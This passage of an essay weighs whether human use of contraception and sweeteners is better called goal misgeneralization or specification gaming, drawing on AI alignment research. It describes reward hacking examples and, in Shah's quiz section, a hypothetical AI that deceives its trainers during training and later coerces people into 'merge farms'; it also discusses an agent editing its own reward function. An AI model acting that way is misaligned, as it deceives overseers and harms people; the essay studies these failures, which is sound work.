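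Occasional exposure to contraception would have changed the outcome. Over 22 ordinary generations, S's advantage multiplies to about 2.78, slightly less than D gains in a single generation with contraceptives. With these figures, D would have won in the long run if one generation in every 23 had had contraception. Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in CoinRun, where the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Withdrawal has presumably always been possible, and perhaps it exposed our ancestors to a weak version of these conditions. That might be one reason why people want children as well as sex, but this is speculation.

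In CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned exactly the same reward, whereas in this example the feedback slightly favours the proxy between S and D. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the real objective: it may depend on simpler features, and it may be denser, meaning that it provides feedback more often. A person eats about a thousand meals a year but has only a few children in a lifetime, so there are far more chances to learn from meals. They mention the human pursuit of food and love here, but only as an illustration, since their evidence comes from game-playing agents.

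*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives experimental support for the claim that an agent pursuing a proxy can score higher on the real objective than an agent pursuing the objective itself. The paper separates a fitness function F, which measures how well an agent's whole life went, from a reward function r, which the agent learns from while it lives. Engineers usually treat the two as one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched for the reward function that led to the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. One candidate was the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent only for whatever raises F. Because the search included this candidate, the best reward could not do worse, and the experiments tested whether it would do better.

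In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one of them, and each worm it ate added one to its fitness. A new worm then appeared at the end of one of the other corridors, and the bird could not see it without standing on the same square. The bird made its plans using a model of the world that it built from experience, and the model wrongly assumed that what it could see at any moment was all that mattered. The researchers varied two parts of the reward. One paid the bird for eating, and the other paid it for doing something it had not recently done in the same place. They averaged the results over 200 simulated lives:

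| Reward | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 60.51 |
| Best combination found | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its whole life. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it got stuck there. The best reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. This reward kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor, and the bird ate nearly seven times as many worms as one that moved at random.

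The other experiment gave an agent two boxes of food. Food was available only at the moment a closed box opened, so an agent did best by running back and forth between the boxes. The researchers tried some 54,000 rewards, and the best one gave the agent a little for opening boxes as well as for eating. Agents with the fitness-based reward tended to wait beside one box for it to close. Some other rewards made the agents open boxes even more often, but these agents did not take the time to eat. A proxy can therefore be too strong even in the conditions under which it was selected.

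Singh and colleagues say the advantage comes from compensating for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. With unlimited time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method, an agent rewarded only for fitness would learn to maximize it. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people's preferences. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better by valuing only descendants, but without that understanding it helps to value eating and sex too.

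This is good evidence that correct feedback can favour proxies, and it explains why D might be at a disadvantage. It does not show what happens when conditions change, because the researchers tested each reward in the same kind of environment they had chosen it for. Every winning reward also gave some credit for eating, the true target, so the proxies supplemented that target rather than replacing it, just as humans love their children as well as sex.

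### Whether our ancestors could have aimed at fitness

One objection to the label is that people could not have learned fitness as a goal. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that someone who tried to maximize it without a detailed knowledge of evolutionary biology would fail badly. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could see the coin, and it learned to go for the coin when the training levels gave it a reason to. If selection could only choose among minds without the concept of fitness, then on this view it produced the wrong goal because the right one was unavailable, and it is misleading to say that the goal generalized badly.

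The objection is strong against inclusive fitness in its exact sense, which involves fractions of relatedness, but weaker against simpler goals that approximate it. "Have as many grandchildren as possible" requires only counting, and anyone who understood God's promise to Abraham of countless descendants could have adopted it. Design D needs no knowledge of genes either. But ancestors with such a goal would still have needed to know which actions led to more grandchildren, and the experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest that this was the harder part.

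Another reply is that people who now understand fitness still don't adopt it as their goal. Biologists can explain exactly how inclusive fitness works, and they use contraception like everyone else. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, illustrates the point with a thought experiment. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that serves your fitness more efficiently. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept, and Soares expects that you would not.

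*Deprecated*, an online reply whose author later marked it as out of date, objects that some people do organize their lives around having children. They choose partners who are healthy and likely to be good parents, and turn down careers that leave no room for a family. It also argues that people can maximize something without feeling that they do. Both points are fair, but the reply accepts that they concern a minority, and wanting children is still different from wanting copies of one's genes. Few parents, for example, would love a child less on learning that the hospital had swapped two babies at birth.

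The availability objection concerns the training period, when the concept of fitness did not exist, while the thought experiment concerns the present, when people have the concept and the means to act on it. Shah and colleagues' condition is about ability in the new setting, so people today meet it even though their ancestors lacked the concept. Still, the objection does limit what we can learn from the human case. That case shows that a mind can come to understand what its training favoured and not be motivated by it, but it doesn't show what selection would have produced if the concept had been available from the start.

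### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares made the human case central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the argument in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", starts from the claim that selection shapes behaviour only indirectly. Selection made people like the taste of sugar rather than energy itself, and once they had more control over their surroundings, they created sucralose. Developers likewise cannot directly give an AI a wish to help people, so they have to train it on outward signs such as approval. With more power than it had in training, the AI might drug people to make them express happiness, or it might have some inner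 preference best satisfied by something as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

The drug example is closer to specification gaming, because the AI obtains the approval that its developers actually rewarded. The sucralose example resembles goal misgeneralization because it depends on an inner preference that happened to fit the training. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to*, on the book's website, develops this idea further. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the training feedback is underspecified and does not favour one over another, and the AI will probably end up with a mixture. As the AI grows more intelligent or moves to a different environment, these drives may lead to very different behaviour.

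Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the suggestion that people would have more children if children were less trouble. Sperm and egg banks let people have many genetic offspring without raising them, yet people have never queued around the block to donate, as they do for video games. This is better evidence than the birth rate because it removes the work of raising a child. Donation still takes effort, especially for eggs, and some countries limit the number of families a donor can help, but a species of D-type minds would compete to donate anyway.

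Yudkowsky and Soares once tested the point with an informal online poll. It asked whether people would pay a "shady superbeing" one dollar to arrange for a million children to be born next year, each with one of their chromosomes, to parents who had agreed to it. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents refused, and only 30 per cent accepted when the price was $10,000. The website equates the offer with having 21,739 children, which is a million divided by 46. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,000, which makes the refusals even more striking. They advise against taking the poll very seriously. Yudkowsky's followers are not typical of the population, some respondents may have distrusted the superbeing, and some may have accepted out of kindness to the children.

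In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the core of the book as the claim that you can't predict much about what a mind will want elsewhere from how selection or training produced it. On this view, nobody could have predicted ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception or peacocks' liking for giant tails. The tails are a weaker example because they win a peacock mates, even though they also make him easier for predators to catch, so they were hard to foresee but are not a failure of fitness.

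The human case only partly supports the claim about prediction. An observer who knew only that evolution selects for fitness would not have predicted that people would like sucralose, or that they would like ice cream frozen but not melted, an example from *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. But someone who had studied the sweet taste receptor could have predicted that a molecule with the right shape would taste sweet, and someone who knew that people desire sex could have guessed that they would welcome a way to have it without pregnancy. Predicting what a mind will want in new conditions requires knowing which proxies it learned. Biologists can find this out for a tongue, but the developers of large neural networks still know far less about what drives the systems they train. The book's case also depends on how closely those systems resemble evolved minds, and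 Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly, while selection had to work through a small genome.

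## The case for calling it specification gaming

Someone who drinks diet soda gets the pleasure of sugar without the sugar, and someone who uses contraception gets the pleasure of sex without conceiving. Similarly, the CoastRunners boat collected points without finishing its race. The CoinRun agent usually lost its reward when it ran on without the coin, so the boat seems the better match at first. Whether the match holds depends on whether the score people are gaming is the number of gene copies they leave or the pleasure their own brains supply.

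### When a score is open to gaming

Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, engineers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. Similarly, a student who copies a classmate's homework can earn a good mark without learning the material.

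The definition concerns behaviour, so a robot arm can meet it without any awareness of cheating. But it requires a scoring rule and an outcome that someone intended the rule to produce. Nobody designed natural selection, so anyone who applies the definition to humans has to say what counts as the rule and what counts as the intended outcome.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put a related idea into mathematics. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the agent trains on. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. The two rewards are "hackable", relative to an environment and a set of possible policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

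J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point but rewards the robot only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises from 0 to 1 while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1. If the owner rewards the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the reward while lowering the value to the owner, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

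Pleasure and reproduction fit the formula easily. Suppose a couple has three policies to choose from, with these made-up scores:

| | Pleasure | Children |
|---|---|---|
| No sex | 0 | 0 |
| Sex without contraception | 8 | 6 |
| Sex with contraception | 10 | 2 |

Contraception adds a little pleasure here because the couple no longer worries about pregnancy. Switching to it raises the proxy from 8 to 10 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 2, so pleasure is a hackable proxy for children. Without the last row, pleasure would not be hackable, because the only remaining change that raises it also raises the number of children. Adding contraception makes the proxy hackable even though the couple enjoys the same things as before.

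This result is weaker than it looks because almost any imperfect proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set includes every possible policy, even those that choose partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Pleasure was a hackable proxy for children long before the pill, because couples could use withdrawal. Skalse and colleagues also describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in practice.

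Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more discriminating definition. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving before anyone optimizes the proxy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Gaming occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of their simulations, the average speed of cars was the proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. The correlation broke down once a program optimized for speed. Later work, such as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), has adopted this definition as a less strict alternative to Skalse's.

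Life in the ancestral environment is a natural choice of base policy for humans, because sex correlated with children there and sweetness with energy. Whether humans now do worse than under that policy is less obvious. Over most of prehistory the human population barely grew, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who survived to have children themselves. The world's current birth rate is roughly level with that, and South Korea's is far below it. Laidlaw's definition would therefore count the human case as gaming in countries with very small families, but not yet for the species as a whole.

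### Gaming fitness itself

The fitness signal is the number of gene copies a person leaves, so people who use contraception to limit their families score worse on it. A couple who stop at one child don't raise their score by enjoying themselves. This undercuts the simplest argument for specification gaming, which is that people exploit a flaw in the fitness signal.

A defender of this version could use "specification" as broadly as Krakovna and colleagues do, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. The ancestral environment would then be a faulty specification because it lacked reliable contraceptives, and people who use them now would be exploiting the fault. But CoinRun would also become specification gaming, because its training levels always had the coin at the far right, so this definition is too broad to separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralization.

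A person would game fitness only by leaving a great many copies of their genes in a way that missed the point of leaving them. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight mentions a possible example, a Dutch man who donated sperm so often that he may have 1,000 biological children. Dynomight argues that anyone who wanted to maximize their gene copies today should forget about friends, sex, money and parenting and do nothing but donate.

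Each child carries half of a parent's genes, so 1,000 children carry 500 times as many copies as two children do. If a rare gene variant had inclined the man to donate, about 500 of the children would have inherited it. Selection would very strongly favour such a variant for as long as clinics accepted the donations.

Whether the donor is gaming his score depends on what the score is for. If it is for spreading genes, he has done that very well by a method nobody in the ancestral environment could have used, and he resembles AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts and proved pivotal. If it is for getting fathers to raise families, he is closer to the robot arm that flipped the block. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds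 of solution, though engineers, unlike evolution, can at least consult their own intentions.

The comparison with AlphaGo is better supported for the donor. Fathers evolved to care for their children because that care made the children more likely to survive and reproduce. The donor's children receive that care from other people, so delegating it does not reduce his fitness. He may have deceived the families involved, but that is a moral objection and does not affect his fitness.

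A stronger candidate is the t haplotype, a stretch of mouse chromosome. Males that carry one copy can pass it to more than 90 per cent of their offspring, instead of the usual half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies are generally sterile. The haplotype does well by the only standard in selection, which is fitness. It looks like cheating because it gains copies without making a better mouse, but making better mice is a purpose that people read into selection. It is hard to see how an organism or a gene could score high on fitness and still miss the purpose of selection.

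### The brain's rewards as the specification

The argument is much stronger if the score is the reward that the brain gives itself. It then has two levels, which connect as follows:

1. Over many generations, selection favours genes that build brains with certain rewards, such as pleasure from sweet food and from sex.
2. Within a lifetime, each brain learns which actions bring those rewards, and its owner repeats them.
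3. In the ancestral environment, the same actions usually also brought energy or children, so people who followed their rewards tended to serve their fitness.
4. People discover or invent actions that trigger the rewards and leave out the results.

In this analogy, the genes are the designer, the built-in rewards are the specification, and the person is the agent. Genes have no intentions, but they help determine what the brain finds rewarding, just as an engineer's code determines what earns a program points. Singh and colleagues made the same division between a fitness function and the reward an agent learns from.

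Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025) that evolution is not a great model for the development of AI, and offers a fictional story with a real designer instead. In one such story, an engineer called Ev designs humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, each for a sensible reason. Pain is meant to keep them from injury, and a detector on the tongue is meant to reward them for eating sugary food, more so when they are hungry. Ev tests the design on the savannah, adjusts it and leaves. When she comes back, people have filled their world with ice cream and cola, "explore" imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house, and take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave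 them.

Unlike natural selection, Ev has purposes, so the people in the story literally get her rewards without achieving her purpose. This closely resembles CoastRunners, with the pleasure of sex in place of the green blocks.

Contraception fits specification gaming less well once other rewards are included. Children also bring pleasure, and a couple who avoid having them give some of it up, whereas the boat more than made up for any points it lost. Contraception is gaming in the full sense only if it raises the couple's total reward. Diet soda has a similar complication, since sweeteners taste sweet but largely fail to trigger the gut's signal, and so meet only part of the specification.

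People are also selective about which rewards they will take in this way. A reader commenting under dynomight's essay points out that most people would happily eat calorie-free food that tasted like M&Ms, and that society accepts a pill that allows sex without children, but that a pill that supplied the emotions of parenthood without a child would strike people as deeply wrong. The reader guesses that humans evolved a general resistance to substitutes for the things that matter most. Even if this guess is wrong, the observation counts against the view that people simply collect whatever reward is available.

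### Reward and the learned estimate of value

The distinction that explains this selectiveness comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, considers agents that have a value function as well as a reward function. The value function is something the agent learns, a running estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. A common way to train it, called temporal difference learning, updates the estimate V for a situation s by

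V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the situation that follows, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child's estimate for soda starts at 0, each can brings a reward of 1 with nothing afterwards, and α is one half. The estimate rises to 0.5 after the first can, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third.

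An agent that plans ahead has to rely on its value function, because it receives the reward for an action only after acting. Byrnes uses this to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming occurs when the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer did not want. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the value function diverges from the reward function, which is most likely for inventive plans unlike anything the agent has tried. The reward function corrects the value function after the agent acts, but for some plans the correction comes too late.

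Liking diet soda is specification gaming under this scheme. Tasting the soda produces a reward, and the drinker's estimate rises to match it. The mismatch is between that reward and its purpose.

Byrnes's own human example, resisting addiction, is by contrast one of goal misgeneralization. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The reward function would rate the drug as good, but the value function rates it as bad, and people act on the value function. Some people go further and alter the rewards themselves. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking physically unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. Byrnes concedes that the example may puzzle readers, since avoiding addiction is plainly a good thing. He answers that it looks good to us because we are the agents, whereas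 a programmer who had written the reward function would be alarmed by an agent that edited it.

The value function takes later rewards into account, so someone who refuses heroin for fear of withdrawal, poverty and illness may be correctly predicting their long-run reward. In that case the two functions agree and nothing has misgeneralized. Byrnes's description fits better when a person would refuse the drug even if it would bring them more pleasure than pain over their lifetime, because they do not want to care about the drug above everything else. Such people probably exist, since few of us would volunteer for a drug that kept us permanently blissful.

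The person who refuses will also usually have higher fitness than the addict. So when the brain's rewards no longer track fitness, a mismatch between those rewards and a person's values can move behaviour closer to what selection favoured.

Byrnes does not apply his scheme to birth control in detail, but under it, enjoying sex with a condom is specification gaming, because the reward function rewards it fully. Deciding against children is harder to classify. People who have never had a child have to estimate how rewarding it would be to raise their own from other people's accounts and perhaps from looking after nieces and nephews. If their estimate is too low, they will turn down something their brain would have rewarded strongly, which would be goal misgeneralization. They may never correct the estimate if they wait until they can no longer conceive. However, respondents without children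 in the UNFPA survey gave much the same reasons for having them as parents did, so their expectations may be fairly accurate.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, takes the idea much further in a critique of Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Turner disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human evolution is the only known case in which optimizing hard for one goal produced minds with other goals. In his view, every person's values are a failure of inner alignment with respect to their own reward system, so such failures have happened billions of times, in slightly different conditions each time. People care about their friends, their country or the truth, and very few care above all about activity in their reward circuits.

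Turner also objects to treating reward as a statement of what the designer wants. He compares reward to a chisel that shapes how an agent thinks. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer has no interest in lifted paws for their own sake and uses the treat to change how the dog behaves. By the same reasoning, the pleasure of sex is not a badly worded instruction to have children, so people who use contraception are not exploiting its wording.

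Turner's argument undermines the version of the case in which people want pleasure and look for loopholes that supply it. It matters less for the definition used by Krakovna and colleagues, under which behaviour only has to score well and miss the intended outcome. A rule that rewards a boat for circling is a bad rule whether or not the agent steering the boat is trying to get points. If Turner is right, however, the brain's rewards can explain only part of contraceptive use. Couples also use contraceptives because they want to finish a degree, look after the children they have, or spend their forties travelling, and those plans come from learned values.

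### Dividing fitness into sub-goals

A person asked why she bought a grapefruit will say that she was hungry or that she likes grapefruit, and won't mention her genes. Dynomight takes this as a reason to split the question of whether evolution "failed" into two questions, how well evolution broke fitness down into simpler sub-goals and how well it got people to pursue them.

To answer the latter, dynomight borrowed a list of seven sub-goals from evolutionary psychology. They gave each a score from 0, meaning modern people disregard it, to 10, meaning they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did:

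| Sub-goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Bodily needs such as food, water and warmth | 9.5 |
| Safety from violence and accidents | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight admits to making up the numbers, and expects other people's to differ but still be fairly high. Friendship scores lowest because television and other entertainments have partly replaced it. Parenting gets a 7 despite falling birth rates because many people go to great lengths to have children, such as freezing eggs, undergoing difficult fertility treatment or adopting at great cost.

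From this, dynomight concludes that evolution failed mostly in dividing fitness into sub-goals. People pursue the sub-goals energetically and ingeniously, even after learning where they came from. But none of the seven involves donating sperm or eggs, so hardly anyone cares about donating, which is now by far the most effective way to spread their genes. In the two-level picture, the sub-goals are the specification, and a specification that omits the best strategy is faulty. Dynomight accepts this, saying that people are happy to "reward hack" the sub-goals, and attributes much of the failure to intelligence, since creatures that can plan are better at finding such shortcuts. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification that a weaker one would miss.

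Dynomight raises the serious objection that selection acts only on gene copies and never optimized anyone for friendship or status. Dynomight answers that if people came to pursue a sub-goal strongly without direct selection for it, direct selection would presumably have done at least as well. The risk is that we choose the sub-goals after seeing how people behave. Modern people are well adapted to watching short videos on their phones, but nobody would count that as a success for evolution. Dynomight therefore considers only goals that mattered for reproduction in the ancestral environment.

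The main counterargument is that most couples who have few children could have and raise another child, without donating sperm or eggs, but prefer not to. This suggests that the parenting sub-goal itself is too weak. Dynomight grants that most people in Western countries could have more children if they cared more about parenting.

How much this matters depends on what the parenting drive rewards. If it rewards people for loving and protecting the children they have, but does little to make them want more, then a mother devoted to her two children satisfies it completely, and the omission is a fault in the specification. If the drive does make people want more children and they override it for a career, the fault lies in how they learned to weigh it. Dynomight's scores cannot settle this, because a 7 for parenting is consistent with either account.

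### Sugar and Goodhart's law

A separate dispute about sugar began as an argument about Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it." The mathematician Scott Garrabrant sorted cases of the law into four types and used sugar to illustrate the type he called extremal, in which a correlation holds at ordinary values of a proxy but fails at very high ones. Sugar was correlated with nutrition and survival while it was scarce, but people sought it out until they had far too much and became less healthy.

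Elizabeth, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, thought the sugar example was wrong. A taste for sugar is a taste for calories, she wrote, and hungry ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies, the packaged cream-filled cakes. On her account, people inherited an open-ended preference for something whose benefits eventually turn into harm, and nobody hacked the signal. She wanted to distinguish hackable proxies from accurate proxies that rest on a mistaken picture of the world, and to reserve Goodhart's law for cases in which the signal no longer tracks what it signals, as with artificial sweeteners. She suggested fruit as a better example, because bright, shiny colours once indicated vitamins and modern plant breeders can supply the colour without them.

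Garrabrant replied that sugar was a good example because Twinkies would have been useful to a forager. People never had much sugar when they "learned" that it was good, and their pursuit of it then took them out of those conditions.

An invented curve helps show where they differ. Suppose the benefit of eating s units of sugar a day is 10s − s², which rises to 25 at 5 units and falls to 16 at 8. If foragers never found more than 3 units, more sugar was always better for them. A taste that rewards people for every extra unit still tracks the amount of sugar beyond 5 units, but not the benefit. Elizabeth has the amount in mind, while Garrabrant says he thinks of sugar as a proxy for what is "good for me".

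Skalse's formula supports each of their verdicts, depending on which true reward they choose. If the true reward is energy, eating more sugar raises both the proxy and the true reward, so sugar is not a hack, but replacing fruit with a sweeter diet drink is, because it raises sweetness and lowers energy. If the true reward is overall benefit, going from 5 units of sugar to 8 raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the taste is hackable simply because it has no upper limit. Garrabrant's choice, overall benefit, is closer to what selection favors, since extra energy helped our ancestors only when it helped them survive and reproduce.

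That choice changes the verdict on sucralose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written anonymously by someone with a background in social science, disputes the book's claim that sucralose shows people doing the opposite of what evolution "wanted". It argues that evolution, insofar as it was trying for anything, was trying to get people to reproduce. In rich countries the taste for energy-dense food has made many people obese, which harms their health and fertility. Sucralose is then "like a patch" that people designed for a drive that had begun to work against them.

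The evidence supports a cautious version of this claim. The weight loss in the sweetener trials favors the reviewer's view, though it was too small to lead to many more children. People's limited appetite for sweeteners also supports that view. As the reviewer observes, nobody seems to be starving or failing to have children because they spend too much time eating Splenda.

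## Three tests for classifying the failure, applied to each case

The case for goal misgeneralization treats selection between generations as the training, while the case for specification gaming treats the brain's own rewards as the training. Someone who accepts both may still want a rule for classifying a given behaviour. Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, has examined three such rules: comparing objectives, checking the feedback the learner received, and looking for the main cause. He found that none of them could classify every failure.

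### A quiz for researchers

In a short quiz, Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each of two failures was outer misalignment (roughly, specification gaming) or inner misalignment (roughly, goal misgeneralization).

In the first scenario, an AI writes changes to computer code on request. Programmers check each change and merge the useful ones into the program, and each merge earns the AI a reward. During training the programmers never misjudge a change. After its release, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that only add useless print statements.

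The second scenario has the same events, but the AI had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to trick the programmers into trusting it while it was already planning the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent because the second scenario is the first with more detail, so anyone sure that the second is inner should call the first either inner or ambiguous. One researcher later defended the answers by arguing that faulty rewards seemed the more likely explanation without the detail about trickery. Shah doubts that many of the others reasoned this way, since he would expect most of them to find the trickery fairly likely from the start. One of his guesses is that people say "outer" when a story describes the training and "inner" when it describes what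 the AI was thinking, though most failures involve both.

It is easy to make the same slip with stories about humans, because the same history can be described in ways that suggest different failures. "Evolution rewarded sex, and then people invented condoms" sounds like a badly chosen reward, while "People came to love sex for its own sake" sounds like a wrongly learned goal.

### Comparing the objectives

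*Goal Misgeneralization* uses three objectives from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is the one they use to build the system, such as a reward rule. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

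The test works well on the standard examples. In CoastRunners, the ideal and design specifications differed. In CoinRun they matched, but the agent's behavior revealed a different objective.

The quiz is harder to classify because the design objective could be either how well the code works, in a programmer's judgement, or whether a programmer clicks the merge button. The two always matched in training, but they don't on the farm, where the captives click without judging anything. If the design objective was the click, the AI is doing exactly what the objective rewards, and the failure is specification gaming. If it was the judgement, the failure is goal misgeneralization. To choose between them, we have to say what reward the AI would have received in a situation that never arose in training. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because its reward is code that anyone can run on a new level.

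Another objection to relying on hypothetical rewards is that a reward the AI never received cannot have shaped it, so it is odd to use that reward to classify the failure. Shah accepts this objection too.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, starts from a similar test. A trained agent placed in a new environment without further training may behave incompetently, behave well, or behave competently but badly. In the last case, Ngo classifies the failure as outer if the bad behaviour scores highly on the original reward and inner if it scores poorly. He adds that this works best when the new environment resembles the old one, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward to a very different environment.

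### Checking the feedback

The feedback test depends only on the feedback given on the actual training data, not on hypothetical situations. If that feedback was bad, the failure is specification gaming. If it was good but the system still behaves badly in new conditions, the failure is goal misgeneralization.

An example from the discussion under *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, shows how this test differs from the previous one. Suppose a reward rule mistakenly gives 100 points for walking through lava, but the training maps contain no lava. The trained agent later encounters lava and walks through it. The objectives test classifies this as specification gaming because the rule is wrong, while the feedback test classifies it as goal misgeneralization because every reward the agent received was correct.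 The feedback test is more useful to an engineer here, since correcting the rule without adding lava to the maps would produce the same agent.

The feedback test still depends on what counts as bad feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful code and nothing else, both quiz scenarios are goal misgeneralization. If it means rewarding useful code written for the right reasons, the programmers in the second scenario gave bad feedback, because they rewarded code that the AI wrote to deceive them. The second scenario is then specification gaming, and the first is ambiguous.

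Even with a fixed definition, applying the test requires a record of the feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to always be informative, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and the paper leaves the case open.

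### Looking for the main cause

Many failures combine slightly wrong rewards with poor generalization. Ngo suggests asking whether the primary cause was the rewards or the learner's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it finds easiest to learn. One way to measure this is by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The rewards are the main cause if correcting a few of them would have been enough, and the biases are if the learner would have gone wrong under almost any rewards.

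Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) blame specification gaming in general on a misspecified task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. Shah thinks looking for the main cause is better than the other tests but hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause.

### Sugar, sweeteners and contraception

To apply the tests to humans, we have to specify the objectives. For selection between generations, the table below uses fitness as both the ideal and the design objective, because there was no designer whose intent could differ from it. For learning within a lifetime, the design objective is the brain's built-in rewards. The ideal is what each reward usually led to in the ancestral environment. Sweetness usually led to energy the body needed, and sex to children.

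| Case | Process | Comparing objectives | Checking feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in abundance | Selection between generations | Mild goal misgeneralization | Mild goal misgeneralization |
| Sugar in abundance | Learning within a lifetime | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |
| Sweeteners | Selection between generations | No clear failure | No clear failure |
| Sweeteners | Learning within a lifetime | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization at the first taste, then specification gaming |
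| Contraception that limits births | Selection between generations | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Contraception that limits births | Learning within a lifetime | Undecided | Goal misgeneralization at first, then specification gaming |

In all three cases, the classification depends on whether we consider natural selection or the brain. Selection favors genes that leave more surviving copies, so it never rewarded sex or sweetness that brought no benefit. The brain does reward them. For example, it rewards sugar that the body has no use for, which makes its reward faulty, while selection still acts against any resulting loss of fitness. That loss is small for sugar and close to zero for diet soda. Diet soda therefore involves no clear failure at the level of selection, but the brain still rewards a sweet taste that came without energy.

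The lifetime classifications depend on the ideal chosen, as in the dispute over sugar and Goodhart's law. Surplus sugar and diet soda are both specification gaming only under the ideal of getting needed energy.

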